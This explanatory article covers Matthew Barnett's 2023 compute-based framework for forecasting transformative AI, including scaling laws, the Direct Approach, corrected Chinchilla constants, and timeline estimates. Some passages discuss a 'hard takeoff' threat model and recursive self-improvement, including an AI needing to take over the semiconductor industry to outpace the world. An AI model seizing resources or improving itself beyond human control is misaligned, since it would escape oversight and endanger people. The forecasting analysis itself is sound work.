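# Matthew Barnett's compute-based framework for the future of AI, and his later views

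## The 2023 essay and its case that computing power drives AI

Matthew Barnett posted the essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 31 May 2023. He was then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence and their economic effects. Barnett bases his forecast of AI on the amount of computing power, or "compute", available to developers, and gives a 47% probability that AI will transform the world before 2043.

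Barnett's framework consists of three claims. The first is that AI will matter most by automating labor, which will probably accelerate economic growth enormously later this century. The second is that the supply of useful compute determines AI progress more than anything else does. The third is that performance on broad, important measures is fairly predictable, at least over short periods. Barnett says that none of these ideas is new and that he wants to defend them as a whole. He says he shares the general outlook with colleagues, but the dates are his own. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* lists the essay as a "Viewpoint", separately from the institute's papers and reports.

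Barnett bases his argument that AI progress is predictable on a 2023 study by his colleague David Owen. Owen found that average scores on BIG-bench and MMLU, two broad collections of test questions, rise smoothly as models grow, even though individual skills sometimes appear abruptly. Barnett thinks the economy is more like the average than like a single skill, because most work consists of many complementary tasks. He concedes that nobody had data on how AI was improving at most of those tasks, so he turned to what he calls the Direct Approach, a theoretical estimate of the compute needed for human-level reasoning.

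### What counts as transformative

Many forecasters ask when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) will arrive, meaning software that can do everything a human can. Barnett finds the term vague: it leaves open whether the software must beat every human, the top tenth or the median one. He also doubts that a single all-purpose system is the right thing to watch for, since a collection of narrow programs could change the world first. So he defines his milestone by effects. The year of transformative AI (TAI) is the first year after 2022 in which any of these happens:

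- gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak;
- world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak;
- fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive.

He mainly has the growth condition in mind. He adds the energy condition in case economic statistics are badly inaccurate, and the population condition in case AI turns out to be a catastrophe and never produces a boom. Because he measures from the previous peak, a rebound from a deep slump does not count. None of the conditions mentions AI, so a large enough nuclear war would also satisfy the population condition.

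### Why automated labor could make growth explode

Barnett's economic argument starts from the textbook assumption that an economy with twice the workers, tools, buildings and roads should produce twice as much. But some of the additional workers will have new ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a tractor. Barnett's example is the chain rule in calculus, and economists usually credit the point to Paul Romer. Doubling the workers and everything they work with therefore more than doubles output, because everyone can use the extra ideas too.

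If doubling every input multiplied output by 2.3, to take an illustrative figure, output per unit of input would rise by 15%. An economy that reinvested a fixed share of its output in more workers and tools would then expand its inputs 15% faster, so the next doubling would come sooner and growth would accelerate. Barnett holds that this effect stays large even if new ideas get much harder to find over time, which is the assumption behind the "semi-endogenous" growth models he uses.

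For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas and raised output further, so growth sped up over the centuries. This loop broke around the middle of the 20th century, when richer societies had fewer children and extra output stopped producing extra workers. AI could restore it, because factories can make chips much faster than families can raise children, and copying software costs almost nothing. If AI can do most important tasks, these models predict what Barnett calls a productivity explosion, a rise of at least tenfold in the rate of economic and technological growth. He grants that governments might deliberately slow it and that physical bottlenecks would eventually stop it, though perhaps only once growth is extreme by present standards. Epoch AI's report on the year gave the same tenfold figure for the leading economies, and listed regulation, physical bottlenecks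 and the pace of automation among the open questions.

Barnett then removes innovation from the model and still gets explosive growth. He takes Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, and supposes that somebody writes software as economically useful per operation as the brain. Running the equivalent of one human for a year would then take about 3.15×10²² FLOP, which would cost about $79,000 at his price of 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. He writes that if the world reinvests roughly 45% of its output in computing hardware, growth exceeds 30% a year even with the price of compute held constant.

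He gives no figure for *w*, the dollar value each AI worker produces in a year, and the result depends on it. An economy with output *Y* spends 0.45*Y* on compute, which buys 0.45*Y*/79,000 worker-years that produce *w* dollars each. If humans carry on working as before, output rises by 30% in the first year once *w* reaches about $53,000. But a dollar buys a fixed number of operations, which the economy has to buy again the next year. To sustain 30% growth on AI labor alone, each year's purchase has to produce 1.3 times the previous year's output, which requires *w* to be about $228,000.

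This is more than the roughly $170,000 the average American worker produces. But the $79,000 pays for a brain-equivalent that runs day and night, 8,760 hours a year against about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so the required output is only about $52,000 per ordinary working year. Compute also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years, and each doubling halves the requirement. The model's weaker part is its assumption that output keeps pace with labor, because AI workers also need machines, materials and land, and the 45% covers only chips.

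Barnett contrasts this with the "hard takeoff" that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom made famous, in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He gives that less than a 20% chance. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but across many firms and fields at once. His main reason is that if progress depends more on scarce computing hardware than on cleverness, an AI that starts out with no power cannot leap ahead without first taking over the semiconductor industry.

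### Compute and data

Barnett argues partly from history. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, both used amounts of compute that would have been prohibitively expensive in 1980. Researchers often expected progress to come from better theories of intelligence, but then found that simple methods began to work once computing was cheap enough.

In 2023 a common worry was that developers would run out of text to train on. Barnett answers with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had found in 2022 that to get the most from a given amount of compute, developers should enlarge the model and the dataset in equal proportion. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments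 of training text). A hundredfold increase in compute thus calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Because data needs grow more slowly than compute, Barnett concludes that compute should generally be the tighter constraint.

The argument also depends on the size of the stock of human writing, which grows far more slowly than the output of chip factories. Even a slowly growing need for text can still outrun a supply that hardly grows. Barnett cites a 2022 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that low-quality internet text would sustain the existing trend until at least 2030 and possibly until 2050. He adds that developers could generate synthetic text, train on images and video, or reuse the same text, although he notes that studies disagreed about how much repetition helps.

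Barnett treats the shortage of data for particular tasks as a separate and more serious problem. Developers first train a model on a vast general corpus (pre-training) and then on a smaller set of examples for a specific job (fine-tuning). How far pre-training can replace fine-tuning depends on the "transfer gap". Barnett defines this as "the maximum possible benefit of pre-training", but his argument depends on something closer to the opposite, the shortfall that remains after pre-training has helped as much as it can. If this shortfall is small, a developer can get good performance on the job by using more compute for pre-training; otherwise, only examples of the job itself will help.

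The gap between language tasks looked small to him, because GPT-4 got leading results on many of them with little task-specific training. His main doubt was robotics, since robots that learn in simulation often do badly in the real world, and few researchers had tried to measure by how much. He therefore expected compute to be the main limit for work done with information, but thought scarce data could hold up automation wherever an essential task has few good examples. Mechanize, the company he co-founded in 2025, later made addressing this shortage its business. He considered it implausible that scarce data would delay automation by 30 years or more. Nearly 40% of American jobs can be done entirely from home, so he thought that automating intellectual work alone could raise economic growth many times over.

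Later evidence on data is indirect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) review others' measurements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study mostly about algorithms. In a large 2024 comparison, Li and colleagues reported that their own carefully filtered dataset gave a tenfold saving in compute, but most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. These gains are useful but small beside the growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also note that frontier developers, who need ever larger datasets, may have to accept worse text. They point to newer datasets that could matter more, and cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that is right, Barnett ranked data too low, though because of its quality and not because the text ran out. None of this evidence measures whether frontier developers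 have run short of data, which remains an open question.

### Where better algorithms come from

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, is a more obvious alternative explanation for AI progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. Barnett suspects that such numbers overstate general progress, because some of the gains come from tricks that help only on ImageNet. Even so, such a fast trend seems to contradict the claim that compute is what drives AI progress.

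Barnett's response begins with the coincidence that algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware in several areas of computing, including chess programs and software for solving certain mathematical problems. One of his sources is a 2013 survey by Katja Grace. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, quote its conclusion that algorithmic gains had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. They also repeat Grace's warning that these estimates are probably optimistic, because people notice problems where progress is fast and have better measures for them, so some of the coincidence may come from the choice of examples.

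Barnett gives three possible sources of algorithmic progress:

- **Theoretical insight.** Somebody thinks of a better method and others quickly adopt it.
- **Scale.** A method does badly on slow hardware and becomes worth adopting only when hardware is fast enough.
- **Experiment.** Finding a good method means trying many candidates, and the trials take a lot of compute.

If algorithms improved through pure insight, there would be no reason to expect them to improve at a similar rate to hardware. There is a reason if they improve through scale or experiment, because faster hardware makes both kinds of improvement possible. Barnett takes this argument from the economist Robin Hanson and concludes that compute is probably the underlying cause of much algorithmic progress as well. He calls this conclusion speculative and asks readers to adopt it only tentatively.

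A reader on the forum objected that hardware and algorithms might improve at similar speeds without either causing the other, because something else limits both. That limit could be how fast researchers can communicate and learn, how fast firms adopt new technology, or how fast the economy that funds them grows. Comparing AI with flight, the same reader noted that airplanes arrived soon after engines became powerful enough, but that the Wright brothers beat rivals who had put engine power ahead of the theory of flight.

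Barnett accepted that theory and compute are both necessary but said that in practice compute had been the bottleneck. He found a common cause of progress in both "somewhat plausible" but saw no particular reason to believe in it. He asked why, if a general factor set the pace, other technologies that share it had not improved equally fast. Computers have improved at an extraordinary rate for 70 years, and algorithms have kept up with them, while most technologies have not. This is a good reply to proposed causes that affect the whole economy. It is a much weaker reply to a cause confined to computing, such as the money and talent that poured into the whole field, which would speed up chips and software together without affecting other technologies.

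Matching rates cannot settle the matter. A better test is whether particular algorithms' advantage depends on the amount of compute, which Gundlach and colleagues examined. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer (the design behind today's language models), replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to the transformer design, they reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 on small models, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

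The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend is extended to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3×10²² FLOP, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from the Hoffmann rule for balancing model size against data, which replaced earlier advice to use less data. Everything else they reviewed contributes a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and 88% of it on a logarithmic scale comes from transformers and the Hoffmann rule, whose benefits depend on scale. At small scales the total might be only 20, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over a decade.

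This is fairly strong support for Barnett's scale explanation, which he had offered with little direct evidence, and the flight analogy still holds. Much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may have been a couple of old ones producing larger gains as computing power grew. But someone still had to invent the transformer, and by this estimate the same computing power would have produced far less progress with LSTMs.

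The numbers are less reliable. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures rest on a very long extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. A factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000 remains unexplained. Their estimates stop at 2023 and leave out the later reasoning models, which produce long chains of working before they answer. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, but required much more computing each time the model is used.

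If algorithmic gains do depend on scale, it is hard to treat them as a separate trend that continues whatever happens to hardware. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. For a series of ever larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a technique that activates only part of the model for each token, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

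The same point bears on how fast AI could improve itself. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute, so a large increase in either one greatly increases capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. In that case, AI systems that took over AI research could find much better algorithms and still have to wait for more hardware before capability rose very far. This is close to Barnett's reason for doubting a hard takeoff. The paper says there is conclusive evidence that algorithmic progress favors large scales, but Gundlach and colleagues are much less confident about their own extrapolations.

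It also means that if compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow too. Compute was still growing in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. This is slower than during the surge of 2023.

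## How the framework estimates the computing required

A forecast based on compute needs some way to convert compute into ability. In his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett treats this conversion as fairly predictable. The main objection in 2023 was "emergence". In 2022, Wei and colleagues had described abilities that small models lack and larger ones suddenly have, which therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps were illusory and resulted largely from all-or-nothing scoring.

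Barnett sides mostly with the second group. He accepts that some tasks are all-or-nothing, such as continuing a number sequence that follows a hidden rule, but he expects scientific reasoning to improve gradually. Steady progress can also look like a sudden jump. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of ten-step problems. Raising its accuracy to 95% per step increases that to 60%, which someone tracking the accuracy of individual steps would have predicted.

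Barnett's main evidence is a benchmark study in which Owen predicted average scores from a model's loss, the standard measure of its error in predicting text. Loss reflects both the amount of training data and the size of the model. However, Owen was fitting existing results, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

Later research supports Barnett for short-range predictions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that a simple power law relates training compute to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. Predicting accuracy directly from compute also extrapolated better than predicting the loss first and converting it to accuracy, because the errors of the two steps compound. This counts slightly against Barnett's estimate, which relies on the loss.

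Long-range prediction looks much worse. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the kind of formula Barnett uses to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other versions that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest run in the data, the versions' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arises because the usual fitting procedure often misses the best fit. But on synthetic data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold.

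### The Direct Approach

Barnett claimed only short-range predictability, but to say when AI will transform the economy he needed a figure for models far larger than any in existence. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) bases the Direct Approach on the assumption that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert cannot tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model must be at least as good as the scientist, because any shortcoming would give it away. A model can also be competent without imitating humans well, as a Go program can beat everyone while playing moves that no human would. The compute needed for a good enough imitation is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. Barnett meant the method to complement Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors", which estimate the requirement from comparisons with brains and evolution.

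The scaling law is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. *L* is the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts human text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, *E*. The two fractions are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

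A judge can use this extra loss to tell human text from the model's. An ideal judge knows how likely the human and the model each are to write any token. If the human is twice as likely as the model to write the next one, that token doubles the odds that the text is human. On a logarithmic scale this evidence adds up, and its average per token of human text is *L* − *E*, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average for the model's text is a little different, but the difference shrinks as the model improves. Halving the extra loss therefore doubles the amount of text the judge has to read. The argument assumes that the statistical properties of language stay constant, so that the averages converge over a long text.

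Real judges need more text than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a "slowdown factor". A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as much text. The number of tokens a human judge needs to recognize a model reliably is the model's "k-performance". In their chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognize a certain model. Nearly all games end sooner, so the model would usually play a whole game undetected.

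Applying this to science requires estimating how long a text must stay convincing and how slow the judges are, so Epoch AI polled its staff on both. Using the average scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, as a reference point, they gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required k-performance. For the slowdown, they gave a median of 53, with a 15% chance of it being below 10 and a 15% chance of it being above 290.

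### A worked example

Suppose the model must write one 5,600-token paper before the judge reaches odds of 100 to 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the ideal judge needs 4.6 units of evidence, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 needs 244. Dividing 244 by 5,600 tokens gives an allowed extra loss of 0.044 per token.

With Hoffmann's published constants (*A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the model that needs the least compute to reach that level has about 5 trillion parameters and is trained on about 1.3 quadrillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (*C* = 6*ND*), or about 4×10²⁸ FLOP in total. The largest training runs of early 2023 used around 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's page gives *A* as 306, apparently by mistake, and using that value would cut the estimate by more than half.

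If the slowdown is 10 instead of 53, the extra loss has to fall to 0.008, and the requirement rises to about 2×10³³ FLOP. This fivefold improvement in the judge increases the required compute about 50,000 times. Required compute rises with roughly the 6.5th power (1/α + 1/β) of the ratio of text length to slowdown, so doubling the length of the paper multiplies the compute by about 90. The middle 70% of the staff's guesses about the slowdown covers more than nine factors of ten in compute, and their interval for text length covers thirteen.

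The estimate also depends on the judge's standard of proof. Barnett and Besiroglu's main graph uses 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. A judge who stops at that level has read less, so the model has to be better. In the example, this raises the requirement about 120-fold, to 5×10³⁰ FLOP at a slowdown of 53.

The estimate depends mostly on the slowdown, which is a guess. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure it. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and say when they were 90% sure whether a human had written it, with rewards for speed and good calibration. In the meantime, Barnett suggested judging the slowdown from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their rule. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can reason coherently for the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should put the slowdown between 10 and 50.

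A commentator on the forum LessWrong later tried to infer the slowdown from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was a machine, and got a value between 5 and 14. This estimate is rough because it assumes that chatbots tuned for conversation follow Hoffmann's formula, but it suggests a value at the high end of the range, which would require more computing. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 guide to the method, tried a slowdown of 2 to 5 in Epoch AI's interactive timelines model, and the median date for transformative AI moved from 2033 to 2076.

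### From an upper bound to a central estimate

In the essay, Barnett concludes that training a model roughly indistinguishable from a human over texts longer than the average scientific paper would probably take less than about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He calls this a "soft" upper bound. It depends on uncertain parameters, and developers may well find a method that needs less compute than imitation. For comparison, Cotra's estimate based on the whole of evolution was about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

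Barnett's own estimate of the computing that transformative AI requires is centered on 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the distribution is roughly normal in orders of magnitude, there is a two-in-three chance that the requirement lies between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ FLOP. He set the center by judgment rather than deriving it from the formula. When readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about it, he said he had taken a few orders of magnitude off the original figure because that figure was an upper bound. He thought a year of algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of two, so the change from 2022 to 2023 algorithms leaves a factor of roughly 500 to his judgment about how far the upper bound exceeds the actual requirement.

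Two months after the essay, Epoch AI added a similar adjustment to its interactive model. It multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between 10²⁵ FLOP and the original estimate by five-sevenths, which turns 10³⁵ into about 10³². The adjustment is consistent with Barnett's, but it is hardly independent evidence because it came from his colleagues.

### The corrected constants

In 2024 Barnett helped to show that the constants he had been using were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. One of the lead authors on Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published formula even less accurate. The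 old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used based on their other two methods.

The new constants are *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. In the worked example, they reduce the requirement from 4×10²⁸ to about 8×10²⁶ FLOP at a slowdown of 53, and from 2×10³³ to about 9×10³⁰ at a slowdown of 10. Most of the reduction is in data, with the 1.3 quadrillion tokens falling to about 44 trillion. The exponent drops from 6.5 to 5.6, so the guessed parameters matter slightly less. When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into a notebook version of the model, the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

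Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports errors in how Besiroglu's team extracted the data, but the correction still holds because the fault in the original program does not depend on the extraction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that Hoffmann's practical advice to enlarge the model and dataset together holds despite various errors in the recorded model sizes. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that their fit agrees with Hoffmann's other methods, but this agreement is weaker support than it seemed, because *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic errors in extrapolations from one of those methods.

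Still, this doesn't make the formula a good guide to the far future. It was fitted to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, so the largest possible run used about 5×10²² FLOP. Even the lowest figure above, 8×10²⁶, is more than 10,000 times larger, and Mlodozeniec and Frei found big disagreements at a scale only 300 times larger. The standard error on *E* alone is 0.03, about two-thirds of the allowed extra loss of 0.044.

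### Objections to the method

Several readers questioned what *E* represents. One argued that it is only the limit for a particular model design and training method, and need not equal the true unpredictability of human writing. Barnett replied that the two should coincide for a sufficiently broad family of models, but conceded that practical limits, such as how much text a model can take in at once, would prevent this. The concession is quite damaging because, at a slowdown of 10, the model may lose only 0.008 per token. If the true unpredictability of human writing is 0.01 below *E*, a model of this family would never meet the target, however large it became, and the method would give no upper bound.

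Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but found the slowdown factor irritating, arguing that judges who knew they were slow could update faster. Sempere thought it more likely that people sometimes take a clue as evidence for the wrong conclusion, and noted that a model might be nearly perfect most of the time but occasionally make an obvious mistake that reveals it, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures.

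The slowdown also weakens the inference that a model is as competent as a scientist if its papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's. In the worked example, a paper that fools the human judge still contains 53 times as much evidence as an ideal judge would need to tell that a model wrote it. This is harmless if the judge overlooks odd punctuation, but if the judge overlooks a false step in a proof, the paper passes even though the model is not as good as a scientist.

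Hoffmann's models were trained on general internet text, and scientific reasoning may be harder to learn. Barnett agreed that he had no scaling data on better text, but replied that the exponents in scaling laws look very similar across kinds of data, even where the other constants differ a lot. He suggested adding about two orders of magnitude to the compute estimate. With Hoffmann's exponents, this correction is right if the extra loss on scientific text is about twice as large for the same model and amount of data. It would be far too small if the exponents were different.

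**Important papers contain something that no earlier paper did.** A model could therefore become very good at imitating the literature while only rehashing it. Sempere had a related worry about whether texts with new discoveries fit the statistical assumptions. Barnett called this a good point and replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems despite having learned from existing text. This shows that imitation can produce novelty, but a poem, unlike a discovery, does not have to be true. The average loss is also an imprecise measure here, because most of the tokens in a paper are ordinary prose and only a few carry the discovery.

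Another reader doubted that the length of the finished paper was the right measure, because an equation that describes nature may be only a few symbols long yet take an enormous amount of thought to find. Epoch AI's interval partly allows for this, since its upper end is the length of about 40 papers, but the compute requirement at that length is many billions of times higher.

Scientists spend money on equipment because they cannot learn everything from text, and Barnett accepted that research needs experiments. He said he was trying to predict when language models could reason as well as humans over long sequences, and that even such models might not immediately have a large scientific or economic effect. He had assumed that transformative AI would follow them, but called this assumption questionable. This leaves a gap in the framework, because he defines transformative AI by growth in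 the world economy, while the Direct Approach estimates, at best, the computing required for a model that reasons well.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that imitating human text was an inefficient way to train and that developers would soon find something better. The critic suggested roughly 10²⁹ FLOP, about four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, as a reasonable central guess. Barnett answered that he had already lowered his estimate for this reason. He was also counting effective compute, which treats better algorithms as additional compute. On that measure he put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about three orders of magnitude, so 10³² FLOP was only 2.3 more steps of that size away.

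The critic was right about the direction of change. Models still begin by imitating text, but since 2024 leading developers have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a grade and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a good grade. This training produced the reasoning models that now do best on difficult problems. Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between the two stages, so it is hard to say how far the balance has shifted.

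If imitation would have been enough at 10³⁵ FLOP, it still would be, so a method that needs less compute does not refute the upper bound. It does make the bound less informative about how much compute developers will actually need. Ho and Berg estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, which would account for one of the three orders of magnitude by which Barnett lowered his estimate. The loss has also become a poorer guide to ability. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding rather than for sounding human, so a model can become better at research while its writing becomes easier to recognize as a machine's.

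The saving probably varies a lot between fields. One of Barnett's readers predicted in 2023 that AI would improve faster in code and mathematics than in other subjects, because a model can easily try something there and see whether it works. For such work, 10³² could be much too high. Where each trial takes months in a laboratory, reinforcement learning has far fewer results to learn from, and developers depend more on what models can learn by imitation.

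## From a computing requirement to a date, and the record since 2023

Barnett turns a requirement of 10³² FLOP into a date using the growth rates of spending on the largest training runs, operations per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. Spending times operations per dollar gives the physical compute of a run. Multiplying that by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, and the forecast date is the year effective compute passes the requirement.

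GPT-4 took roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is 6.7 orders of magnitude short of the requirement. In 2023, Epoch AI's trend showed the training compute of notable AI systems growing 4.2-fold a year, or 0.62 orders of magnitude. This already includes both higher spending and cheaper hardware. Better algorithms add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year if they improve as fast as they did in image recognition. At the combined rate of 1.02 orders of magnitude a year, the gap would close in 6.6 years, in late 2029. Barnett's essay also gives 2029 as the single most likely year.

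The largest training runs had grown more slowly. Barnett told a reader that the record rose from about 3×10²³ FLOP in 2017 to 2×10²⁵ in 2023, or 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, the gap would take about nine years to close, giving a date of 2032.

Because growth is exponential, large errors in the requirement change the date little. An error of three orders of magnitude, Barnett's standard deviation, shifts it by three years at the faster pace and four at the slower one, as long as the trends last. But spending cannot grow like this for long. At Barnett's price of compute, which halves every 2.1 years, the late-2029 run would cost about $70 billion. If the requirement were 10³⁵ FLOP instead, the run three years later would cost about $1.8 trillion, or 1.5% of world output in 2023. In that case, developers would probably run out of money before they reached the requirement, and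 the date could be decades later.

### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

Epoch AI's interactive model repeats this calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It caps spending on one training run at a share of gross world product (80% interval: 0.0137% to 1.46%) and also caps algorithmic progress. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. Epoch AI says the results illustrate what extrapolation implies and do not represent the overall view of the model's authors.

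The model also dates a different event from Barnett's. It estimates when developers will be able to afford the training run for transformative AI, defined as AI that would transform the world once widely deployed. Barnett estimates when world output or energy use will actually jump by 30%, or the human population will collapse.

| Forecast | What it dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's interactive model | An affordable training run of sufficient size | Median 2029; 57% by 2030 |
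| Barnett, if nothing intervenes | The transformation itself | Probably within 15 years, so by 2038 |
| Barnett, all things considered | The transformation itself | Median 2045; 47% before 2043; 22% not before 2100 |

The model's median used to be 2036. In July 2023 Epoch AI lowered the compute requirement, and in October it raised the assumed growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. The new range is based on all significant training runs rather than only the largest. The choice between these two sets of runs also accounts for the difference between 2029 and 2032 in the calculation above.

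Barnett's "if nothing intervenes" condition excludes coordinated delays, substantial regulation, great-power war, other large catastrophes and a global depression, and assumes that his basic picture of the world is right. His overall forecast allows for all of these possibilities, including that his picture is wrong. He expected regulation to cause a substantial delay, which six months before the essay he had guessed would be 3 to 10 years. He had also entered a similar computing requirement into researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, which gave about 2032 for 30% growth. He added about four years to that date because most of the world's labor is partly physical and robots were still unimpressive. His median falls 16 years after his most likely year because some of the delays may never happen and others could last decades.

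Full automation could, however, arrive sooner than a simple extrapolation implies, because the extrapolation leaves out that AI that automates part of the economy can speed up the trends that produce better AI. In Davidson's model, full automation arrives around 2040 with this feedback and in 2053 without it.

The early part of Barnett's curve is the least reliable guide to what he believed. It first showed a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030. Lukas Finnveden pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that an aggressive version of Davidson's model gave a 28% chance of full automation by then, even though full automation is a harder target. Barnett replied that he should probably have put 3–6%, and raised the plotted figure to 5% and later to 18%.

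Much of this rise came from the plotting tool. Barnett drew the curve on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose sliders could not keep it near zero until 2027 and then raise it steeply. He first gave up the steep rise, then changed his mind and accepted what he considered an unrealistically high probability before 2027. The text that Epoch AI hosts still gives only about 1% for the first four years. The 2029 peak may also be partly an artifact of the tool, because in the comments Barnett put the peak at about 2032.

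Outside forecasters expected the inputs to grow far more slowly. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the early version of the model with predictions from a 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 89 experts. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest runs to grow by 6–11% a year and the experts by 6–20%. Both groups also expected slower algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' predictions and to 2052 with the experts'.

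The forecasters themselves thought even these dates were much too early. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth, which is a lower bar. The experts' figures were 65% and 16%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the model's central assumption, that enough compute brings transformative AI.

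### The argument against very short timelines

Barnett based his 1% on an estimate of the computing power of the world's AI chips. In 2023 Nvidia was selling about $15 billion of data-center hardware a year. Allowing for past sales and improvements in hardware, Barnett estimated that it would take less than $75 billion of H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip, to match all the AI chips in the world. At $30,000 each, $75 billion would buy 2.5 million H100s. At a generous 4×10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, they could perform 10²² operations a second.

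If software as efficient as the human brain appeared overnight, these chips could run 10 million human-equivalent workers, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. Barnett allowed for 10 to 100 times more, because AI workers might match the best humans and would never sleep, but even a billion is fewer than the roughly 3 billion human workers. A chip factory takes about three years to build, and businesses need time to adopt a technology. He concluded that growth above 30% was very unlikely within four years.

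This is an argument about deployment, since Barnett thought it "at least somewhat likely" that developers would train something close to AGI within the same four years. He expected pre-training such a model to take 3 to 9 months, fine-tuning and safety testing another 6 to 12 months, and its spread through the economy 1 to 3 years.

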